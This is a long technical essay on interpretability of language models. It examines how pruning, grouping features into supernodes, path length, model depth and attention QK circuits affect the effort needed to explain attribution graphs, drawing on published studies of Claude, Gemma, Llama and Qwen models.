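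Chen and colleagues also found that ranking features one at a time misses some that matter only in combination. For example, features P and Q might each recover none of the behaviour alone but 0.2 of it together, so each looks useless by itself. They therefore test features just below the cut-off in pairs with a sample of those already chosen, and promote the ones that add more jointly than separately. On the Mary-and-John task, 50 features chosen this way match the fidelity of 75 chosen by a baseline method.

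They count the reduction from 75 features to 50 as a saving of a third, since an automatic labelling system charges per feature. That saving is in the labelling part of the cost, aN. The saving on connections could be larger, because 50 features have at most 1,225 pairs between them, against 2,775 for 75. But the features that the method rescues are those whose role depends on other features, and their connections may be harder to understand than average.

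The budget also applies to one prompt at a time. Across a whole dataset, every feature selected for at least one prompt needs a label, and there can be far more than 50 of these.

### Grouping features into supernodes

Pruning leaves many features that do nearly the same job, and analysts merge these into supernodes. In the acronym graph, for example, the "say D_" supernode contains six features and the "say _A" supernode contains one. Ameisen and colleagues group features that respond to similar text, promote similar outputs or have similar connections, depending on what they want to show. They prefer groups whose members strengthen one another and affect later features in the same direction.

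The software then combines the edges between members of two groups into a single edge. For each member of the target group, it adds up the edges from the source group, then takes a weighted average of these totals. Each member's weight is the fraction of its input that comes from outside its own group, so a member that mainly amplifies other members of its group has less effect on the result. If one member gets all its input from outside and receives 0.4 from the source group, and another gets half from outside and receives 0.2, the combined edge is (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5, or about 0.33.

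Grouping nodes, like pruning them, reduces the number of connections by a larger factor than the number of nodes. If an analyst sorts 55 nodes into 10 groups, the number of possible connections falls from 1,485 to 45. Published diagrams owe much of their readability to grouping. Ameisen and colleagues did it by hand and describe it as labour-intensive, subjective and likely to lose information.

Attempts to automate the grouping by clustering features, either by what they write or by their edges, did not produce all the groupings needed. One reason is that the right grouping depends on the question. The three "Digital" features belong together when only the first letter matters, but another prompt might depend on the differences between them.

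Larger dictionaries add to the work of simplifying a graph, because a single step in the model's computation can appear as different features on different prompts, and someone has to recognise that they are equivalent. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. One feature in the smallest dictionary, with 300,000 features, was active on six of the prompts, but almost half of the "during" features in the largest, with 30 million, were active on only one.

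### Attempts to automate the grouping

One attempt at automation, Patel and colleagues' system, sorts written descriptions of features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, sort features by their behaviour instead. A language model writes four or five variations on the main concepts of the original prompt. The system records where each feature is most active on these variations and uses fixed rules to assign it one of four roles: recognising a particular word, recognising a family of related words, responding to a relationship, or promoting a word as the next output. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode.

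For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph from Gemma 2 2B had 1,182 features after an initial cut. The system grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A graph annotated by a person used 21 features in five supernodes, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The automatic graph covers more of the computation but uses about 22 times as many features, so the scores are weak evidence of which grouping is better.

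Birardi and Paulo tested the groups more directly by trying to make the model answer with the wrong capital. They suppressed the groups for one state and strengthened those for Texas. The answer changed to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states when the groups for the Dallas prompt were automatic, and for 38 when they were made by people. The groups for the other states were always automatic, because nobody had annotated those graphs. Random features never worked, and features picked purely for high influence worked for at most 6 states, even with about 100 features per attempt.

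Influence helps decide which features to keep when pruning, but a list of the most influential features does not show which of them represent Texas. Swapping groups worked less often on other subjects, succeeding for 78% of pairs in questions about books, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. The test shows only that changing the groups changes the answer, so it leaves the edges between groups largely unchecked.

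### What a pruned graph leaves out

Some features are left out before pruning starts. An attribution graph contains only active features, so it omits any feature that another one keeps inactive, even if that suppression matters. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with the "can't answer" features in Haiku. They found them by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known name such as Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and concentrating on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. An analyst can add an inactive feature to a graph, but must first suspect that it matters.

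Suppression between active features does survive, but the influence score doesn't distinguish it from excitation. In the small example, a's direct edge to the output is −3. If a's other edges are positive, a also provides three quarters of the input to c, which contributes +6 to the output, so the route through c contributes about +4.5. The two routes partly cancel, leaving a net effect of about +1.5. If the direct edge were +3, the net effect would be about +7.5, but a's influence would still be 0.75.

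Error nodes also limit what a graph can show, whatever the pruning threshold, because they have no inputs and a path that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model that refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

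The most direct loss from pruning is the minor paths. Each feature typically receives many small inputs, which together may matter more than the few large ones that remain. In the small graph, removing b makes c appear to depend entirely on a, although a quarter of c's input came from b. If the model spreads one concept over ten weak features and represents another with a single strong one, pruning is more likely to remove the first.

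Published diagrams leave out still more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those indicating that a prompt is a maths problem. They don't measure how much of the output the final diagrams explain.

Pruned graphs are still hard to read. The paper lists four reasons under "Graph Complexity": many features and edges survive pruning, concepts are spread across several features, each feature has many small inputs, and one feature can affect another along several paths of different lengths or even opposite signs. Better feature labels would do little to fix the last two, which concern connections. Mazur and colleagues looked at only 50 to 100 nodes in each of about 150 graphs, although the median pruned graph had more than 300.

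### Does size reflect the model or the threshold?

The size of the attribution graphs published so far depends mostly on the pruning threshold. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep important paths while making graphs a manageable size. If researchers tune a threshold until graphs are readable, the graphs' readability can't show that the underlying computation is simple. It also can't show that larger models will have graphs of the same size, since researchers could readjust the threshold for each model.

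The computing budget also affects graph size. Mazur and colleagues trace back from at most 1,000 features per graph and lump the rest together as errors. In a test on 30 graphs, raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 increased the pruned size from 317 nodes to 652, but the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose only from 0.66 to 0.69. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) has the same default thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues and a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. A prompt would reach that limit at about 85 tokens with 88 active features per token, or at about 32 tokens with 235. For longer prompts, the size of the starting graph depends more on the limit than on the prompt.

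A fair comparison between models would either fix completeness and count the nodes and edges needed to reach it, or fix the number of features and compare how much they explain. Chen and colleagues' results allow a small version of the second test. With 200 features per prompt, Gemma 2 2B recovers 0.55 of the behaviour and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B recovers 0.43, so the larger model doesn't need a bigger circuit here. However, the results vary a lot between prompts, and the two models come from different companies and have separately trained dictionaries. The test also counts only features, and a 200-feature circuit could have a few hundred connections or many thousands.

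## Are longer chains of computation harder to explain?

Two components compose when the later one uses what the earlier one computed. In the acronym example, the "say DAG" feature composes with the "say D_" and "say _A" features by responding to them. Composition is the usual argument for giving a network many layers, because a component can use only results from earlier layers. Depth barely changes the number of possible pairs of features, but it greatly increases the number of routes through the network. If each route needed its own explanation, deep models would be far harder to explain than we would expect from counting connections.

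### Counting the routes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an early Anthropic paper on small transformers without MLPs, gives the simplest count of the routes from input to output. It treats each attention pattern as fixed, so a head only multiplies its input by a constant matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. A layer with h heads then turns the stream x into x + H₁x + … + Hₕx, a sum of 1 + h terms. Multiplying out L such layers gives (1 + h)^L terms. Each term is one route, which in every layer either goes through one of the heads or skips the layer.

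GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. A route can pass through any one head in each layer or skip the layer, so there are 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes through the heads alone. There are only 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. A model with twice as many layers would have about four times as many pairs but 23 trillion times as many routes.

| Heads on the route | Number of routes in GPT-2 small |
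|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 10 or more | 22 trillion |
| Any number | 23 trillion |

About 94% of the routes pass through at least ten heads, so analyzing every route of up to three heads would cover almost none of them.

When one attention head copies information that an earlier head has moved, the pair behaves like a single extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If one head copies from the previous token and a later head does the same, together they copy from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues suspect this is why they often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back. Virtual heads could also do more abstract jobs, such as finding the subject of the previous clause. The number of ordinary heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of virtual heads made from two heads grows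 with the square of the number of layers, and the number made from three grows with the cube.

### How much the long routes contribute

Many routes can together have a small effect. Elhage and colleagues measured the effect in a two-layer model by running it repeatedly on the same text. They recorded the attention patterns in the first run and kept them fixed in the later ones. In the second run, they saved each head's output but left it out of the residual stream, so only the direct route from input to output remained. In the third, they added the saved outputs back, which allowed routes through one head but no further. Each additional run allowed routes through one more head, and they took the improvement in the model's predictions over the previous run as the contribution of routes of the newly allowed length.

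Single heads accounted for most of the improvement and virtual heads for little of it, and the authors concluded that virtual heads shouldn't be a priority when explaining a model of this kind. However, two layers are the fewest in which heads can compose, and the authors expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models. Because the test keeps attention patterns fixed, it also leaves out composition in which one head changes where another attends, which was the only important kind they found in this model.

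Even when long routes matter, nobody has to read them one by one. Suppose a graph has five steps with ten nodes each, and every node connects to all ten in the next step. It has 100,000 routes from the first step to the last but only 400 edges. The edges contain all the information about the routes, and the influence matrix adds up the routes in a single calculation. Each edge in an attribution graph is already a sum over many routes through attention heads.

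Depth therefore doesn't multiply the effort the way it multiplies the number of routes. It could still raise b, the average effort to understand one connection, if links deep in a chain are harder to interpret or check than links near the input. The total effort, N(a + bk), would then increase even if k, the number of connections per feature, stayed constant.

### Average path length

One measure of an explanation's depth is the average number of edges on a path from an input token to the output, weighted by path strength. In the small graph used to explain pruning, two-edge paths carry 0.40 of the influence and three-edge paths carry 0.60. The average path length is 2 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.60 = 2.6, which equals the graph's total influence.

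Ameisen and colleagues leave out paths that start at error nodes, so their average path length describes only the part of the computation they can trace. On one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, they report an average of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, both with 10 million features.

The difference comes mainly from amplification, in which similar features in successive layers activate one another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer feature can write directly to all later layers, so the cross-layer graph replaces this path with Copenhagen features in layer 1.

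A cross-layer transcoder can simplify the analysis. An analyst who sees seven Copenhagen features in a row would probably group them into one supernode anyway, and the transcoder saves that work. It also avoids a problem that Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking, in which a per-layer dictionary lacks a suitable feature at just one step of the chain and the analyst can't trace the path back any further.

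The shorter graph may instead hide part of the mechanism. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other through the layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this loop. If the original model has the loop too, the cross-layer graph gives a simple but wrong account of how the model reaches its answer. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the original model at several layers, so the shorter graph would save less effort overall.

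Path length also helps explain why the two kinds of dictionary had similar completeness scores on the "telephone" prompt but very different replacement scores. If each node gets a share c of its input from known sources, a path with n edges has a roughly cⁿ chance of containing no error. Using the completeness scores as c and the path lengths above as n gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the per-layer transcoders. The actual replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck, but longer paths are enough to account for most of the gap. By the same arithmetic, only about 18% of the influence would survive a seven-step path in the per-layer graph.

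### Errors compound over layers

Besides omitting what the dictionary leaves out, as calculated above, a graph can be wrong about what it includes, and this also gets worse with depth. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change to the original model and to the simplified copy that the graph describes, then comparing the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The discrepancies grew substantially over subsequent layers.

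The direction of the predicted effects became less accurate gradually, but the paper describes the damage to their magnitude as potentially catastrophic. The suspected cause is normalization, a step in which the original model rescales the stream before each layer reads it. The simplified copy keeps the scale fixed at its original value, so it can't adjust when an intervention makes the stream larger or smaller.

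Direction was slightly less accurate and magnitude considerably less accurate with larger dictionaries, even though these leave less of the model's activity unexplained. An analyst therefore can't come to rely on longer chains just by training a larger dictionary.

Researchers usually test a graph by suppressing a group of features and checking whether later groups change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues describe a weakness of this test for long chains in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their interventions hold the model's activity at chosen values up to a particular layer, so effects before that layer agree with the graph's direct edges by construction. After that layer, the results can disagree with the graph, either because the graph missed another mechanism or because the indirect effect it predicts doesn't exist in the original model. The researchers therefore put the most weight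 on changes in the model's final output. These changes confirm that a group of features matters, but they can leave the steps in between uncertain.

### Recalling facts in several steps

The standard test case for composition is a question whose answer requires an intermediate fact, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could first compute that the state is Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Haiku uses both routes in parallel.

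Their interventions mostly affected one half of the question at a time. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the "say a capital" features were largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly intact. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements for Texas that weren't US states worked only when the team applied them more strongly.

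Two steps of reasoning here take four edges in the graph: from the word "Dallas" to Dallas features, to Texas features, to "say Austin" features, and to the output. This is still an easy case because each intermediate step has an obvious name. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the published successes capture only a small part of what the model does.

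Shortcuts make it hard to know how many steps there are to explain. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because the actor and the country often appear in the same texts, or because it is a common answer. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues removed questions whose first subject and final answer might have appeared together in the training data.

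*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trains models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out the intermediate step, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. A model may therefore know both facts and still have no two-step chain for an analyst to find.

More recent models manage longer chains. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, when models had to answer immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. If every step had the same independent chance of success, the two-step results would predict about 46% and 17% on three steps. Both models did worse than that, so a third step seems harder than the second. This limits how many recall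 steps an analyst is likely to find in a single prediction, though the limit appears to be rising.

The steps also don't have to occur in the expected order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines questions with two, three and four steps that GPT-J and Llama 3 answered correctly. It uses Patchscopes, which inserts a model's internal activity into a separate prompt to find out what information it contains. For three-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer could be decoded from the last token at about layer 5 on average, but the two intermediate facts only at about layers 15 and 18. This doesn't fit a circuit that works out one fact per stage in order. It also doesn't prove that the model skipped the intermediate facts, since information can be present in a layer without being used there, and the model may have worked them out at an earlier token. But an analyst who looks for the steps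 in logical order may search the wrong layers.

### Do deeper models build longer chains?

If larger models used their extra layers to build longer chains, explanations would get longer as models grew. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It argues that the number of layers is the main limit on how much reasoning a model can do in one pass, and that the number of possible steps grows in proportion to the number of layers. The survey cites an experiment on a five-step task in which intermediate results appeared in some layers, but the model ran out of layers before reaching the answer.

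Measurements on existing models suggest that much of their extra depth does not build longer chains of computation. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at a time, mainly on school maths problems, and recorded how much every later layer's output changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects on later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected the current prediction just as much, but had little effect on later layers and almost none on the predictions for later tokens. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token.

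In an attribution graph, such layers would add many nodes and edges without making the chains much longer, because each added feature would act on the output directly.

Csordás and colleagues also compared two models of different depths, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B. They trained linear maps to predict the activity in each layer of the larger model from each layer of the smaller one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the middle layers of both models. They interpret this as the same computation stretched over more layers. If they are right, a per-layer graph of the deeper model would have longer chains of similar features, like the Copenhagen chain, and a cross-layer transcoder could merge many of those features. The measured path length would then depend more on the type of dictionary than on the difficulty of the computation.

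*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) measures effective depth across the Qwen 2.5 family. One of its measures compares what each layer writes with what is already in the residual stream. Layers in the first half of a model tend to cancel existing content, and later layers tend to strengthen it. Effective depth is the layer at which this switch occurs. The table gives results for the instruction-trained models on everyday reasoning (HellaSwag), school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (AIME 2024).

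| Model size (parameters) | Layers | Everyday reasoning | School maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 43 | 46 | 43 |

Effective depth grows with the number of layers, staying between 58% and 75% of the total. Models don't use more layers for competition maths than for school maths. The measure is rough, and two others the team tried gave higher values, often more than 80% of the layers. However, one of these gave an effective depth of 1 for a small model on school maths, and the authors acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

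A constant share still gives deeper models more layers in which composition can happen. The 32-billion-parameter model has 43 such layers on everyday reasoning, compared with 16 in the smallest model. The count grows more slowly by another measure. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) fits a linear approximation to each layer and counts the layer as effective if its nonlinear part matters enough to performance. All 12 layers of a 12-layer model were effective, but only 18 of the 32 layers in a deeper model were. A nearly linear layer adds little to explain, because an analyst can include its effect in the edges between the features on either side.

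*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) distinguishes between layers that build increasingly abstract results, layers that refine an estimate in small increments, and layers whose contributions average out like those of an ensemble. It finds that most layers in language models don't build increasingly abstract results. A deep network can therefore have fairly short chains of distinct steps.

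### Do harder problems use more layers?

The average over many prompts could hide longer chains on difficult ones. Csordás and colleagues checked for this with 20 questions at each level of difficulty, scoring how deep in the network the influential layers were. The score didn't rise with the number of steps in a question or with the official difficulty of maths problems.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) that earlier tests were too loosely controlled to detect the effect. They generated short family stories that require the model to combine 2 to 10 relationships. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Every answer is a single token, which keeps the computation within one prediction and avoids averaging over a long answer.

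Curth and colleagues read off a provisional answer at every layer, as though the remaining layers did nothing. In some larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference and performed poorly overall. The researchers also swapped internal activity between pairs of stories that differed in one relationship, to see when each piece of information moved between tokens. With longer stories, models generally spread this work over more layers. The researchers describe the evidence from these ordinary models as limited.

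The effect was clearer when the team retrained all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. Harder stories then took more layers to solve, especially in the larger models. But this training destroyed the models' general language ability, and they did worse on stories longer than those they had trained on. Adjusting only the attention parameters preserved general ability and let the models handle longer stories, but their provisional answers emerged at about the same layer for easy and hard stories. Layers that a general model needs for ordinary language may not be available for longer chains of computation.

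These results make it unlikely that chains lengthen in proportion to depth in ordinary use, but they don't rule out longer chains on the problems that matter most. They come from models of at most 70 billion parameters, and the tests that found no effect used broad averages.

Models can also reason for longer without using more layers, by writing out their steps. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen models with versions trained to produce long written reasoning and found no significant difference in effective depth. The reasoning versions' improvement seems to come from the additional text. Writing out the steps moves the chain of computation from the layers into the tokens, where some of the intermediate steps are easy to read. But longer text brings more edges per feature, even if no single prediction becomes deeper.

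### Graph shape and correct answers

Attribution graphs offer a more direct test, because researchers can compare their shapes on right and wrong answers. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions using retrieved documents. For each of three sets of questions that require facts from several passages, they built graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers by Llama 3 8B. To make the graphs manageable, they merged the features at each token, so each node represents a token.

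Graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections per node on all three sets, and the team found the same pattern in Qwen 3 8B. Correct answers also relied more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while wrong answers relied more on early ones. The team suggests that the model often fails by matching surface features of the question and the documents instead of combining the evidence. If so, an analyst has the most to explain when the model does the task properly, and path length and the number of connections increase together.

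The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about depth. The team measured the longest path in each graph, not the average path length weighted by influence, so a few weak edges could lengthen it, and the longest path tends to grow with the number of edges. They also compared different questions, and those the model answered correctly may differ from the others in ways that affect the graph.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested which properties of a graph predict errors. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with per-layer transcoders and made a graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. A classifier used the graph's statistics to predict whether the step was wrong. On arithmetic it scored 92.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the best method that didn't use graphs scored 76.5.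 On school maths problems the scores were 70.2 and 62.6.

They then removed one group of statistics at a time. The arithmetic score fell to 88.3 without the statistics on the strength and influence of individual features, but only to 90.9 without those on the graph's shape, such as its density and how central each node is. The groups overlap, so this doesn't show that shape is uninformative, but most of the signal was available from the feature statistics. The patterns also varied by task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on school maths, so no single graph shape marked a mistake.

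In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The classifier flagged the step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the error to one very active feature in the last layer, associated with multiplication. When they switched it off, the model added first and got the right answer, 147. The problem had several steps, but the model had written them out, and switching off a single feature in the last layer was enough to correct the mistake.

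## How much does explaining attention add?

Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to a particular token. Explaining this adds a second set of connections, and how many there are depends on the number of attention heads and active features.

### The two halves of a head

The query–key half of a head, or QK circuit, determines where the head attends. It multiplies the residual stream at the current token by one matrix to get a query vector, and multiplies the stream at that token and each earlier one by another matrix to get key vectors. The dot product of the query and a key is the attention score for that pair of tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of shares that add up to 1. The output–value half, or OV circuit, determines what the head copies. It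 reads certain directions from each token and writes corresponding directions to the current token, in proportion to the shares.

Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention pattern, which makes the OV circuit a fixed linear step that they can include in the edges but leaves out the QK circuit. Many later graphs, including those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), are built the same way.

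### What frozen attention leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is called induction, where the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what came next. The graph by Ameisen and colleagues has direct edges from "Sally" features to the output, so it shows only that the model produced "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, not that "Aunt" matters. Earlier methods could explain induction in two-layer models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that this case might be a regression.

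The same gap appears with a multiple-choice question. Haiku answers "B" when asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer to features on and just after the letter B in the question, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many other prompts where attention was central and their graphs were "essentially useless".

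### Counting pairs of features

An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so each of its terms involves two features, one at each token:

term = a_q × a_k × w

Here a_q and a_k are the activations of the query-side and key-side features, and w is a fixed weight for that pair in that head. The score is the sum of these terms, plus terms for a constant bias and for the part of the activations the dictionary doesn't capture.

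Suppose two features are active at each of two tokens, all with activation 2. If two of the four feature pairs have weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and the other two have weights of zero, the attention score is 2 × 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 × 0.3 = 3.2. Doubling the number of active features at both tokens would double the list of features but quadruple the list of pairs.

With 88 active features per token, each pair of tokens has 88² = 7,744 terms. A ten-token prompt has 55 pairs of tokens, so one head has about 426,000 terms, already twice the 200,000 edges between features in the whole graph with frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "quadratic explosion in complexity".

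The 426,000 figure is an upper limit, because a head can read only features from earlier layers. If features are spread evenly over 12 layers, the average head has about 125,000 terms, and a model with GPT-2 small's 144 heads has about 18 million. That is roughly 20,000 terms per active feature, compared with the earlier figure of 230 edges per feature.

Terms and edges both grow with the square of L0 and of prompt length, so the ratio between them changes little with L0 or prompt length, but it does change with the number of heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and at the same L0 the same prompt would have about 140 million terms. If every term needed explaining, k, the number of connections per feature, would rise with model size even when L0 stayed constant. But most of the terms may be negligible, as most virtual weights are.

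### Tracing attention one head at a time

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended Anthropic's graphs to cover attention. The method identifies which heads carry an edge, then analyzes why those heads attended where they did.

An edge between transcoder features can combine paths through attention heads in different layers, sometimes too many to separate. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge can then pass through several heads in the same layer, but never through heads in successive layers. But effects through MLPs are no longer linear with this method, and the edges may be hard to interpret or hold only for one prompt.

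Each edge now has a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. The attention part is a sum over the heads in one layer. A head's contribution, called its head loading, is the product of the two features' activations, the strength with which its OV circuit turns one feature's direction into the other's, and the head's attention share between the two tokens. For the heads with the largest loadings, the software then calculates the QK terms for that pair of tokens and lists them by size.

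This greatly reduces the number of terms that someone has to read, though not the number in the score. Many edges between the same two tokens depend on the same few heads, so an analyst can use one list for all of them. The software can also add up each feature's terms over all its partners, which replaces 7,744 terms with 176 totals, though the totals don't show which features work together. Kamath and colleagues call their approach "simple, albeit somewhat brute force".

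### What the traces showed

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that bring "Sally" to the second "Aunt" search both for any name and for names of aunts and uncles. Suppressing the "name of aunt/uncle" features in the key-side input to these heads made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic aunt names. A separate group of heads had already marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. These heads' attention scores come mainly from first-name features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

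The intervention had to cover between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They therefore suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed these features on option B and strengthened them on A or C. The explanation does not show how the model knows that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features seem to come from "1945" and "end of World War II" features, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

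The clearest case for tracing attention is a yes-or-no question. Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer get strong inputs from "banana", and the small differences between those inputs don't explain the opposite answers. The difference comes from two groups of attention heads. Pairs of yellow and banana features raise the attention scores of one group and lower those of the other, and pairs of red and banana features do the reverse. Strengthening a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

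In these examples, an analyst needs only a few kinds of feature pair for each group of heads, so there is far less extra reading than the raw count suggests. But these are selected cases, and Kamath and colleagues call even one with two independent kinds of pair "a dramatic oversimplification". Softmax also makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of the others, so a full explanation of why the model attended to B would include why it attended less to A and C. The method provides the scores for all of them, but doesn't automatically identify which suppressing effects matter.

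A list for one prompt may not transfer to others, either. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the head behind the multiple-choice answer across a broad sample of text. The head also helped classify sentiment and track speakers in a dialogue, with entirely different features each time. Its OV circuit always copied content from the attended token, and all the variety was in the QK circuit. Their best guess is that the head has one general function, selecting content that the model has marked as relevant, but they aren't fully convinced.

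### Heads that share a job

Some heads have several unrelated jobs, so a single head isn't always a sensible unit to study. Luger and colleagues describe an early head in Haiku that helps track line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words. The feature pairs for years seemed to cover everything from 1000 to 1999, but the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986.

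The opposite problem is attention superposition, in which several heads perform one function together. An analyst would then have to read a separate QK list for each head, and each list would also reflect that head's other functions. Ameisen and colleagues warn that looking at single heads could then be misleading.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether models divide jobs among several heads. They used a dictionary in which each feature moves between tokens through a learned mixture of one layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This shows that mixtures of heads give a more compact description, but not that the model itself divides jobs this way.

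He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, found that about 25% of the attention units they learned were spread over several heads. A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an example. Luger and colleagues want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. One of He and colleagues' units, which copies "you" in repeated phrases, is split almost equally between two heads, but both already do induction on their own.

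### Replacing the attention layers

Researchers have also tried to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. Jermyn and colleagues trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate an original layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the team couldn't resolve the training difficulties.

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), the version from He and colleagues, uses thousands of units per layer. Each unit writes in a single direction, and only a fixed number are active on any token.

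| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | 6,000 | 32,000 |
| Lorsa units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |

In automated tests on Pythia-160M, the units were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features. Some units make sense only in combination. When Llama computes 36 + 62, three of them together pick out the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

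Lorsa adds 4,096 attention nodes per token to the raw graph, since 128 units are active in each of Llama's 32 layers. That is many times the number of active features in the transcoders discussed earlier. But each node has one output direction and one attention pattern, so researchers don't have to work out which heads carried an edge. The QK circuits are still complicated. He and colleagues kept them at full size because accuracy fell significantly when they reduced the dimensions.

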